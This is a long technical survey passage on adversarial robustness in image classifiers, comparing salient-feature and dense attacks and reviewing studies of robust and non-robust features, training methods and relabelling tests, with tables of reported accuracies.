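$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}, \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

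The strong feature, $x_1$, is right with probability $p$. The other $d$ features are weak. Each is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted slightly, by $\eta$, towards the class. A single weak feature barely helps predict the class. But the average of all $d$ of them has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{d}$, so its sign gives the right class more than 99% of the time if $\eta$ is at least $3/\sqrt{d}$.

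An attacker who can move every value by $2\eta$ can shift the mean of the weak features from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, which makes them look as if they came from the other class. Tsipras and colleagues set $p$ to 0.7 and prove that a classifier with clean accuracy $1 - \delta$ has accuracy at most $\frac{7}{3}\delta$ under this attack. After the attack, an input of class +1 whose strong feature is right looks just like a clean input of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong, so a classifier that labels the clean input correctly must mislabel the attacked one. The factor of $\frac{7}{3}$ arises because such attacked inputs are 0.7/0.3 times as common as the clean ones they resemble. More training data doesn't help, because the limit comes from the data distribution.

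Their paper covers only the dense attack. This report adds the salient attack and the numbers below as an illustration. Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and there are 10,000 weak features with $\eta = 0.02$. The salient attack can change any one value, either by reversing the strong feature or by moving one weak feature by 6, roughly the full width of its usual range. The dense attack can move every value by 0.04.

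| Features used | Clean | Salient attack | Dense attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 97.7% | 97.4% | 2.3% |
| Both, weighted by their evidence | 99.2% | 89.6% | 9.3% |

The average of the weak features has a mean of 0.02 in the direction of the class and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the wrong sign only when it falls more than two standard deviations below its mean. Moving one weak feature by 6 shifts the average by only 0.0006, but moving all of them by 0.04 against the class shifts its mean from 0.02 to −0.02. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.04 never alters its sign.

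Ordinary training leads to the classifier in the last row, which scores an input by $\ln(0.95/0.05)\,x_1 + 2\eta \sum_{i>1} x_i$. Training on the salient attack leads to the one in the middle row, which puts no weight on $x_1$ because the attacker can always reverse it. Removing that weight raises accuracy under the salient attack from 89.6% to 97.4% but lowers accuracy under the dense attack from 9.3% to 2.3%. In this model, training on the salient attack therefore makes the classifier more fragile under the dense attack, but most of that fragility was there before. The ordinary classifier already relied heavily on the weak features, and training on the salient attack does not penalize that reliance.

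Training on the dense attack instead makes the classifier rely on the strong feature alone. If the attacker can choose between the two attacks for each input, no classifier does much better than guessing, because each attack disguises one of the two sources of evidence.

There is some evidence for the dense case. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier gave some weight to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, including pixels in the background. The adversarially trained classifier gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label was below a certain threshold. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels achieved similar robustness. They did not run a matching experiment with a sparse attack.

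### When the prediction should hold

The prediction depends on the salient attack changing few values. For an average with equal weights, the damage depends only on the total change in the harmful direction. The dense attack in the illustration makes a total change of 400. Moving 67 weak features, less than 1% of all features, by 6 each makes a total change of 402 and does about the same damage. Training on that attack would penalise the weak features about as much as dense training does.

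The same arithmetic roughly applies to pictures. In a CIFAR-10 picture, changing 97 of the 3,072 values across their full range would shift an equally weighted sum as far as changing all of them by 8/255, and the JSMA variants could change up to 112. Most pixels are neither black nor white, so their values can't move that far in the harmful direction, and no real network is an equally weighted sum. Still, a sparse attack may need a tighter cap than usual on the number of changed values to avoid disrupting the faint patterns.

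Each value also needs a limited range. Without that limit, moving one weak feature by 400 would do as much damage as the whole dense attack. Pixels have a limited range, but many networks use activations with no upper limit, so an attack that pushes one activation far enough could spoil a feature that depends on thousands of them.

The weak features must also lie outside the area that the attack can change. If the attacker could overwrite half of them along with the strong feature, the classifier could rely only on the other 5,000, and its accuracy would fall to 92.1%. In a photograph, the part that shows the object's shape often contains fine texture too, and a large change to that part can destroy both. The network would then have to rely on faint patterns elsewhere, perhaps in the background.

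Finally, the model has only one strong feature, while a real object usually has many. Suppose an object has nine, each right 90% of the time and independent of the others. A majority vote is right 99.9% of the time, and 99.2% of the time even if the attacker reverses one of them. Small dense changes don't affect the vote. A network trained on salient-feature attacks could therefore learn to use more of an object's obvious features instead of faint patterns, and would then become more robust to both kinds of attack. The model can't be used to predict whether a network would do this or rely on faint patterns in practice, because that depends on the images and on what is easiest for the network to learn.

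### Training that suppresses the strongest features

Some existing training methods stop a network from relying on its strongest features, though they were designed to improve accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images. *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced Representation Self-Challenging (RSC), which trains a network to classify images with its most influential activations switched off.

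RSC works on the output of the last convolutional layer, a 7 by 7 grid with 512 channels in a standard ResNet. At each training step, it computes the gradient of the true class's score with respect to these activations and averages it over the channels to get one number for each of the 49 positions. It then zeroes the activations at the third of the positions with the largest averages and updates the whole network using the remaining activations. A second version averages over the positions instead and zeroes a third of the channels. The best setup used both versions and applied them to only a third of the images in each batch.

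Huang and colleagues tested RSC on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on three of the styles and tested it on the fourth. RSC raised the average accuracy from 79.9% to 85.2%. About half of the gain came from the sketches, where accuracy rose from 70.6% to 80.9%, while accuracy on photographs stayed about the same. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, RSC raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 77.2%.

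Muting the most influential activations, those with the largest gradients, gave the best average on PACS, at 85.2%. Muting the strongest activations gave 82.9%, still better than the 81.2% from muting random ones.

These results suggest that when the features a network relies on most are muted, it can learn others that work well on unfamiliar images. But muting is much milder than an attack. An attacker could turn the strong feature into evidence for the wrong class, while RSC only removes it from some images. In the model with one strong feature, muting it in a third of the inputs does not push the classifier to reduce the feature's weight, because the feature still indicates the correct class 95% of the time when it is present. RSC therefore encourages a network to learn additional features while keeping the ones it has.

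The feature sieve, or SIFER, suppresses features more forcefully. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2023) attaches a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer and trains it to predict the class from the features there, without affecting the main network. At regular intervals, the method freezes the auxiliary network and changes the main network's early layers until the auxiliary network gives every class the same probability. This erases the features that made the class easy to predict at that depth, so the later layers have to use other information.

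In one test, every image combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to identify the class. An ordinary network used only the digits. Tiwari and Shenoy then chose one half of each test image at random, so the digit and photograph no longer predicted each other. The settings for the sieve in the table come from validation images in which only the photograph predicts the class.

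| Training | Digit random | Photograph random |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 100% |
| With the feature sieve | 62.4% | 48.9% |

Guessing gives 50%, so the fall from 100% to 48.9% shows that the sieve stopped the network from using the digits, but the network used the photographs only slightly better than before. The sieve worked much better on coloured digits, where colour was the easy feature and shape the hard one. With the colour chosen at random, accuracy rose from 57.0% to 99.5%. Suppressing a strong feature may therefore lead a network to use another feature well or hardly at all, even in simple tests of the same design.

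The sieve also improved accuracy on several collections of real photographs. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier ImageNet classifiers got wrong, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 40.0%. Some researchers call such photographs natural adversarial examples, although nobody has changed their pixels to fool a network.

Neither study's main experiments tested the networks against small dense changes, and good accuracy on unfamiliar images doesn't establish that a network is robust to them. A network that recognises a dog in a sketch as well as in a photograph has presumably learned something about shape, which might also make it more robust. The ImageNet-UA results below, however, include networks with high clean accuracy and almost no resistance to small attacks.

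### Features in densely trained networks

Two other studies did measure robustness to small dense changes, but in networks trained on such changes. Earlier defences switched off the activations that mislead these networks. *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* (Kim, Cho and colleagues) examines whether those activations are worth keeping.

The FSR module sits after a late layer. A small network gives each activation a robustness score, and a mask based on the scores splits the activations into a robust part and a non-robust part. The scoring network learns to put activations that support the true class in the robust part, and those that support the most likely wrong class in the non-robust part. A second small network adjusts the non-robust part so that it also helps predict the true class. The module adds the two parts and passes the result to the next layer.

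Kim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at 8/255. With FSR, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.1% to 46.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.0% to 81.5%. They also passed only some of the activations forward.

| Activations passed on | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Robust part only | 45.8% |
| Non-robust part, unadjusted | 28.4% |
| Non-robust part, adjusted | 44.5% |
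| Robust part and adjusted part | 46.4% |

The non-robust part of the activations gave the right answer far more often than the 10% expected from guessing, so it carried some information about the class. A network that stops using it may lose that information. The non-robust part's accuracy was still low, perhaps partly because the later layers had learned to work with the combined activations and weren't used to seeing one part alone. The study doesn't show what a network would learn from a salient-feature attack, because its training and test attacks were all small and dense.

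Adversarial training can also discard useful features for reasons mostly unrelated to how easily an attacker can corrupt them. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) study features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. For each class, they multiply every activation in the next-to-last layer by its weight for that class to get the feature's contribution to the logit, then average each contribution over attacked test images of that class. If two classes have similar lists of contributions, the network is using the same features for both.

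For example, suppose a network has three features: wheels, car roofs and truck beds. If their contributions are (2, 1, 0) for cars and (2, 0, 1) for trucks, the cosine similarity of the two lists is 0.8. If the network comes to rely mainly on the roofs and beds, with contributions of (0.5, 2, 0) and (0.5, 0, 2), the similarity falls to 0.06. Adding up the positive similarities of all pairs of classes gives a single measure for the whole network.

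Wei and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet, on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes with small dense attacks. Robust accuracy on the test images peaked after pass 108. The use of shared features rose until about then and had fallen substantially by the end of training, along with robust accuracy. They suggest that wheels help to rule out birds and frogs but also raise the logit for "truck" when the image shows a car. Early in training, the benefit outweighs the harm. Later, when the training loss is already low, the network can reduce it further by no longer using wheels and memorising details instead.

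This explanation fits another of their results. When the training labels came from a teacher network that gave some probability to similar classes, both the use of shared features and robust accuracy fell much less. But the evidence is still mostly correlational, since the late network also differs from the early one in other ways. For salient-feature training, the explanation implies that a network can lose a useful feature and become less robust without moving to faint patterns. The effect was stronger with larger training attacks, so it may also matter for attacks with no small size limit.

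### Robustness to attacks not used in training

The prediction is one case of a broader question, which is whether training on one attack protects a network against others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) created ImageNet-UA in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* to measure this. They trained 48 networks on eight attacks, then tested the networks both on attacks they were trained on and on new ones. The attacks include ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, one that warps the image, one that changes its JPEG-compressed form, and three that add adversarial fog, snow or striped noise.

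A network's score for an attack is the sum of its accuracies at six attack sizes, divided by the sum of the best accuracies that networks trained on that attack achieved at those sizes, times 100. A score of 50 means the network was half as accurate as the best networks trained on that attack. The "unseen" score is the network's average score over the six attacks other than ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The results are for ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, and attack sizes are on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

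| Training attack | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Unseen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, size 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, size 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, size 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞, size 8, and ℓ2, size 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |

Training on small dense attacks helped against unfamiliar attacks. But as the size of the ℓ∞ attack used in training grew from 4 to 32, the network became more robust to that attack and less robust to nearly all others, including ℓ2 attacks. Testing with ℓ∞ attacks alone would have shown only the improvement. Training on a stronger salient-feature attack could also make a network less robust to other attacks, and testing with only that attack would miss the loss.

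Another network in the study was trained on images with random noise added to small patches, a concentrated change but not an adversarial one. The noise raised the ℓ∞ score of an ordinary ResNet-50 only from 2.7 to 4.5, and the unseen score from 13.2 to 16.2. Random noise is a weak substitute for an attack, so this is at most a small hint that training on concentrated changes does little against dense ones.

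*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) provides a more direct comparison. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on several attacks and tested them all on small ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes. The spatial attack in the table shifts parts of the image slightly, and the recolouring attack changes its colours. Neither attack has the usual small ε limit in pixel space.

| Training attack | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, size 1 | Spatial | Recolouring |
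|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% |
| ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% |
| Spatial | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% |
| Recolouring | 93.4% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% |
| Perceptual, own activations | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet's activations | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% |

The network trained on the spatial attack clearly shows the predicted pattern. It had good clean accuracy and resisted its training attack more than half the time, but small dense changes fooled it almost every time. The recolouring network was nearly as fragile. On 100 ImageNet classes, both networks had at most 2.6% accuracy under the small attacks. An ordinary network had 0.0%, so the training seems to have left an existing weakness in place, and these tests can't show whether it made the weakness worse. Warping and recolouring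 also aren't salient-feature attacks, so the comparison supports the general argument more than the specific prediction.

The last two rows show perceptual adversarial training (PAT). Its training attack can change the pixels freely as long as the LPIPS distance between the original and the attacked image stays within a limit. LPIPS compares a network's activations on the two images, rescaled so that layers and positions count comparably. The network can be the one in training or a fixed ImageNet network such as AlexNet. Like D²B, PAT limits how much the attack can change activations inside a network, but it does not favour strongly activated features.

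The PAT networks had useful robustness to all the other attacks in the table, although they weren't trained on any of them. They even withstood the spatial and recolouring attacks better than most of the networks trained on those attacks. This is probably because PAT's training attack covers many kinds of change. In a test on 100 ImageNet classes, nearly every image that was vulnerable to an ℓ2 or a spatial attack was also vulnerable to a perceptual one, while the images vulnerable to ℓ2 attacks only partly overlapped with those vulnerable to spatial attacks. But PAT is not a general solution, because the strongest perceptual attack still reduced the accuracy of the two PAT networks to 2.1% and 9.8%.

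PAT is therefore evidence against a simple version of the prediction, in which moving the limit from the pixels to the activations is enough to make a network fragile to small dense changes. Fragility depends instead on whether the training attack can still make such changes. The results of PART and dual-perturbation training fit this explanation, since both kept their resistance to PGD and trained on attacks that included small changes across the image. These results don't cover training on an attack that can only make large changes to a few features.

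There is little theory to predict how far robustness will carry over, so the only reliable way to find out for a particular network and attack is to test it. *Position* (2024), a paper on defending against many kinds of attack, notes this lack of theory and adds that stronger regularisation can improve robustness to unfamiliar attacks but lowers clean accuracy. It also notes that the ImageNet-UA project later grew to 18 attacks but used only eight of them, at three strengths, to keep the evaluation manageable.

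### Testing a particular classifier

A suitable test would measure the same network's accuracy on clean images, under the salient-feature attack used in training, under small ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, and under several other attacks not used in training. The results are informative only when compared, because high accuracy under the training attack means little if the network has lost accuracy on clean images. If an ordinary network does equally badly under ℓ∞ attacks, the trained network's low accuracy there also means little.

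The comparison therefore needs at least three more networks with the same architecture and training data. The first is trained normally, to show how fragile the network would have been without adversarial training. The second is trained on PGD attacks, to show how much robustness is achievable. The third is trained on changes of the same number and size as those in the salient-feature attack, but in random places, to show whether targeting salient features made any difference.

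| Accuracy of the salient-trained network under small dense attacks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Clearly lower than after ordinary training | Training moved the network towards more fragile features |
| About the same | Training left the existing fragility alone |
| Clearly higher, but lower than after PGD training | Some robustness carried over |
| Close to that after PGD training | The prediction fails for this network and attack |

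The dense attacks have to start at very small sizes, because an ordinary network already has almost no accuracy at 8/255. In Mangla and colleagues' experiment, the network that trained on saliency maps from an ordinary teacher was clearly more fragile than the ordinary network at 1/255, but at 4/255 both had almost no accuracy. (Those training changes were dense, so this doesn't test the prediction either.) The model with one strong feature behaves similarly. If the attacker moves every value by 0.01, the classifier that uses both kinds of feature is still right 94.0% of the time and the one that uses only weak features 84.1%, but at 0.04 both appear to fail.

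The tests must also use strong attacks, such as AutoAttack with several random starts, and rule out misleading gradients and saliency maps with the same checks as in the training loop. People need to look at a sample of the attacked images to confirm that they keep their class.

Attacked images can also hint at what a network relies on. Tsipras and colleagues attacked their networks with a much larger ε than they had used in training. For networks trained on ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks, the changed images showed recognisable features of another class, and many looked like real members of it. For ordinary networks, they looked like noisy copies of the original. If attacking a network trained on salient-feature attacks also produces noise, the network probably relies on patterns that people can't see. If the attack produces ears, wheels or wings, the network has more likely learned to use several of the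 object's visible features.

None of these measurements shows that the fragile patterns predict the class. A small dense change can also fool a network by exploiting accidents of its training that are unrelated to the label, and only a relabelling test can distinguish these from predictive patterns.

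## Whether the perturbations carry predictive features

A relabelling test trains a new network on adversarial examples labelled with the attacker's target class, then measures its accuracy on clean, correctly labelled images. This accuracy shows whether the perturbations themselves contain information about the target class. The network trains normally on a fixed set of images and is not expected to become robust. Adversarial training, by contrast, keeps the true labels so that the network learns to ignore the perturbations.

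### Training on images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that, for example, assigned every frog to "horse" and every horse to "ship". They changed each image slightly, by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, so that an ordinary classifier gave it the target label, and stored the image under that label. A picture labelled "horse" might therefore still look like a frog. They then trained new networks on the relabelled images. The accuracies below are for these networks on clean test images. Restricted ImageNet groups photographs into nine broad classes of animals.

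| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random targets, frogs appear about equally often under every label, so recognising a frog doesn't help to predict the training labels. The new network can only learn to predict "horse" from the changes the attack made. It classifies 63.3% of clean photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, which means that the patterns the attack added to produce the answer "horse" also occur in real pictures of horses. If the changes only exploited quirks of the first classifier, clean photographs wouldn't contain them and the new network would do no better than guessing.

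Fixed targets make the test harder because the shape of a frog then predicts the label "horse" throughout the training set. A network that learned only such shapes would get every clean test image wrong. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy, so it must have learned the faint patterns despite the easily visible cue. These patterns are useful features in the sense defined earlier, but non-robust under small ℓ2 changes, since one such change was enough to add them.

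A small change could also slightly strengthen visible features, such as by making the frog browner. Goh (2019) calculated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy with random targets. Fixed targets guard against this because a slight trace of horse would have to outweigh a clearly visible frog.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* raises another objection, that the new network might be reconstructing the first one from a large number of its answers, a process called distillation. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the test works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network can't be copying the first one's parameters. It could be copying the features, but that is what they hypothesize. They also trained five architectures on fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that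 learned most from these images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often, as one would expect if they tend to learn the same fragile features as the ResNet-50.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing useful

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples for which the test fails. His attack on a network $f$ also uses ten other networks $f_i$, trained on the same data from different random starting points. It minimises

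$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big]$$

where $t$ is the target class and $y$ the true one. The first part pushes $f$ towards the wrong answer, while the second keeps the other networks on the right one. If the attack added a pattern that really predicts the target class, the other networks would probably respond to it too, so the loss discourages such patterns.

Nakkiran compared this attack with PGD on CIFAR-10, with limits of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 2.5 in ℓ2. He then ran the relabelling test with fixed targets. The last column shows how often the new network applied the training set's rule to clean images, for example by classifying a frog as a horse.

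| Attack | Fooled the attacked network | Fooled a newly trained network | Relabelling test: correct | Relabelling test: followed the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His examples fooled their intended target almost every time but hardly ever fooled another network, and the network trained on them learned the visible shapes. Even with PGD, the new network did not always follow the faint patterns. It followed the visible shapes more often after the ℓ∞ attack and the faint patterns more often after the ℓ2 attack.

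He also gives a toy problem in which small changes fool a network although the data contain no fragile pattern to learn. The images are all black or all white, with slight noise in every pixel and the wrong label on 10% of them. A simple linear rule would withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But he trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 images until it fitted nearly all of them, including the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 per pixel then changed its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data, so the weakness came from memorising the wrong labels.

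Ilyas and colleagues accept these results and reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. If some do, repairing a network's individual flaws will not make it robust. They add that Nakkiran's images fit the trend in their own data, where the changes that carry over to other networks are also the ones a new network can learn from. Nakkiran's results also count against the distillation objection, because his images record the first network's answers as faithfully as PGD's do, yet the new network did not reconstruct the first one from them.

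Nakkiran points out that training on stored adversarial examples with their *true* labels can teach a network to misclassify clean images. Suppose an attacker pushes every frog image towards "horse" and the defender correctly labels the results "frog". The network can then learn that faint horse patterns mean "frog", and misclassify clean horses. By symmetry with the 43.7% above, such changes to the CIFAR-10 training set could make a network give the attacker's chosen label on 43.7% of clean images. Varying the targets or recomputing the attack during training should weaken this effect.

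### Separating data features from one network's flaws

If some adversarial examples exploit predictive features and others exploit flaws, the next step is to tell them apart. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, do so with an ensemble of four more networks, which have the same architecture and training as the attacked one but different random starting points. Such networks usually end up with similar decision boundaries, presumably because they learn the same predictive features, while each has flaws of its own. Averaging their output probabilities gives $\tilde f$, and the measure is

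$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{src}) \,\|\, \tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{\rho_{y_{src},\,y_{adv}}}$$

The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the ensemble's probabilities for the original image and for the attacked one, which is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The denominator $\rho$ is the average distance between clean images of the two classes, measured the same way. Suppose clean frogs and clean horses are 0.8 apart on average. If an attack makes one network classify a frog as a horse but moves the ensemble's probabilities by only 0.04, $JS_\Delta$ is 0.05, and the attack has probably found a flaw in that network. A value near 1 means the attack changes the ensemble's probabilities about as much as replacing the frog with a real horse would.

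Crawford and colleagues first checked the measure by repeating the relabelling test on CIFAR-10. Ordinary PGD examples gave accuracies of 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed targets, while examples made with Nakkiran's method, which have a low $JS_\Delta$ by design, gave 11.3% and 7.8%.

The other check applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that the network had seen during training. A feature that the network learned under these transformations should survive them. With PGD changes of up to 16/255, 95.1% of the attacked images kept their target label after a random transformation. Of the non-transferring examples, 3.9% kept the target label and 85.7% returned to the original label. Both checks compare extreme cases, so they are weaker evidence about images with values of $JS_\Delta$ in between.

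The next table shows how the mixture changes with attack size for ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, under ℓ∞ PGD with 100 steps. The last two columns give the share of *successful* attacks with a very low $JS_\Delta$.

| Network | Attack size | Accuracy under attack | Below 0.01 | Below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
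| Ordinary | 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 36.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 16/255 | 14.2% | 7.5% | 24.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 3.5% |

Weak attacks on the ordinary network often exploited its own flaws, while stronger ones mostly manipulated features that the ensemble shares. As the attack got stronger, the share of successful attacks that exploited flaws fell from the start, but their number rose at first because more attacks succeeded. At 1/255, the attack succeeded on only about a third of the images, and about a fifth of all images had low values (below 0.10). At 3/255, it succeeded on nearly all of them, and close to two fifths had low values. For the adversarially trained network, the same shift from flaws to shared features required much larger changes.

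The two weaknesses also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network so that its loss stays low when its parameters change slightly. At 1/255, it reduced the share of successful attacks below 0.01 from 23.1% to 0.5%. But the average ℓ2 change needed to manipulate the shared features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. SAM seems to have removed many flaws without making the features more robust, so a gain in accuracy under very weak attacks doesn't prove that a network has learned better features.

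Crawford and colleagues expect flaws and data features to lie on a continuous scale, and warn that the measure will fail where separate training runs give very different networks. They measured how the mixture changes with attack size only for dense ℓ∞ attacks, so the shift towards shared features may not occur in the same way when an attack changes a few pixels a lot or has no pixel limit. Attacks such as JSMA normally stop as soon as the label changes, so a low $JS_\Delta$ might mean only that the image lies just across the boundary.

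### Learning from changes to a few pixels

Relabelling tests on sparse changes are closer to a salient-feature attack. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) reports such tests and explains why relabelling can succeed for a simple network.

Their theory covers two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a network with one hidden layer, fixed output weights and unlimited training time in infinitely small steps. It also requires the training images, treated as lists of numbers, to be nearly at right angles to one another. An earlier theorem then implies that the network's answer for any image $z$ is the sign of

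$$g(z) = \sum_n \lambda_n y_n \langle x_n, z \rangle$$

where the $\lambda_n$ are positive weights. Each training image $x_n$ in effect votes for its own label $y_n$, with a strength that depends on how closely $z$ matches it. The most effective ℓ2 change of size $\varepsilon$ towards a target label $t_n$ is

$$\eta_n = \varepsilon\, t_n\, \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k}{\big\|\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k\big\|}$$

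The change is therefore a combination of all the training images, with those from one class added and those from the other subtracted. It consists entirely of class information, though it may look like noise to a person.

A new network trained on the relabelled images gives the sign of

$$g_{adv}(z) = \frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n t_n \langle x_n, z \rangle}{\sum_n \lambda'_n} + \varepsilon\, \frac{g(z)}{\big\|\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k\big\|}$$

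The fraction on the left contains the votes of the visible images under their wrong labels. The rest is the original classifier's rule times a positive number. With random targets, the wrong votes largely cancel. If $z$ weakly resembles many training images, which seems likely for most test images, the wrong votes are at most on the order of $d/N$ and the original rule is on the order of $d/\sqrt{N}$, for $N$ images with $d$ values each. With 10,000 images, the original rule is therefore about 100 times as large, ignoring constants. The exceptions are test images that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest, because a few wrong labels can then determine the prediction.

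In an experiment on artificial data, the team added ℓ2 perturbations to 10,000 images of random noise. A network trained on these images alone correctly classified 99% of the original data when each image had 10,000 values, and 63% when it had 100. A network trained on noise without perturbations got about 50%, the same as guessing.

Kumano and colleagues extend the argument to changes of a few pixels. In a linear classifier, for example, such an attack picks the pixels with the largest weights. These are the pixels where the weighted sums of the two classes differ most, by the formula for $g$. If the attacker brightens one of them in every image that gets the label "horse", the new network learns that a bright pixel there suggests a horse, which also holds on average for clean images.

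The experiments on real data used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with deeper networks than the theory covers. "Random" means one of the nine wrong classes, chosen at random, and "fixed" means the next class in the list. The noise column gives results for perturbations added to random noise instead of pictures.

| Dataset | Few pixels, random | Few pixels, fixed | Few pixels, on noise | ℓ∞, random | ℓ∞, fixed |
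|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.4% | 0.7% | 33.2% | 89.1% | 10.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10.5% | 1.3% | 26.2% | 61.4% | 22.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 54.9% | 16.8% | 9.9% | 77.2% | 51.5% |

The CIFAR-10 results are the best evidence that sparse changes carry predictive features. With fixed targets, the network scored 16.8%, which is above the 10% expected from guessing and the near-zero score expected if it had learned only the visible objects. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the fixed-target networks did far worse than guessing, so they had probably learned the visible shapes. The claim that changes to a few pixels contain enough information to classify clean images is therefore true only for some datasets and labels. Dense ℓ∞ changes gave higher accuracy than sparse ones in every comparison except those on noise, where the two were about equal.

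A failed relabelling test doesn't prove that the perturbations contain no class information, since other content in the images can hide it. On Fashion-MNIST, the network learned nothing useful from perturbed pictures of clothes, but reached 26.2% when the same kind of perturbation was applied to random noise (noise column) and was the only meaningful content. Kumano and colleagues suggest that a few pixels may not be enough to override a garment that fills much of the picture. On CIFAR-10 the reverse happened, perhaps because random noise is too unlike photographs for the network to apply what it learned.

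These experiments don't fully establish the link between the theory and practice. The theory requires $\varepsilon$ to shrink as the training set grows, while real attacks use the same $\varepsilon$ regardless of the training set's size. The theory's assumptions also don't cover the ten-class convolutional networks used in the experiments.

Even a successful test with sparse changes doesn't fully answer the central question, because it shows only that a feature is non-robust under the attack that made the images. The bright pixel in the "horse" example, like the single-pixel feature described earlier, would survive a small dense change.

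An unbounded attack may change an image so much that the target label becomes correct, as when a 3 turns into a 5. The new network can then learn about fives from the visible strokes instead of hidden patterns. This probably wasn't common in Kumano and colleagues' sparse MNIST experiment, since correct labels on many redrawn digits should have raised the accuracy with fixed targets above 0.7%. The risk is greater for attacks through an image generator, which can change the whole picture.

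### Fragile details of visible objects

The patterns that a relabelling test uncovers look meaningless to people, but they may be parts of something people recognise. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many fragile features are "entangled", meaning that they respond to small details of visible features, such as the texture of a dog's nose within the shape of the whole dog. Alternatively, a fragile feature could be a statistical quirk of the dataset that is unrelated to the dog.

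To test this, they trained networks on relabelled images, as Ilyas and colleagues had, so that the networks would learn fragile features. They then tested these networks on images meant to contain only robust features. They made each image by starting from a randomly chosen picture and changing it until it produced nearly the same activations as the real test image in the next-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network. That network's ℓ2 training limit $\varepsilon$ determines how robust the features are.

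| Test images | CIFAR-10, random targets | CIFAR-10, fixed targets | ImageNet-9, random targets | ImageNet-9, fixed targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.8% | 21.9% | 49.2% | 38.3% |
| Robust features, ε = 1/4 | 22.1% | 12.8% | 24.6% | 21.8% |
| Robust features, ε = 1 | 21.4% | 13.2% | 31.4% | 23.7% |
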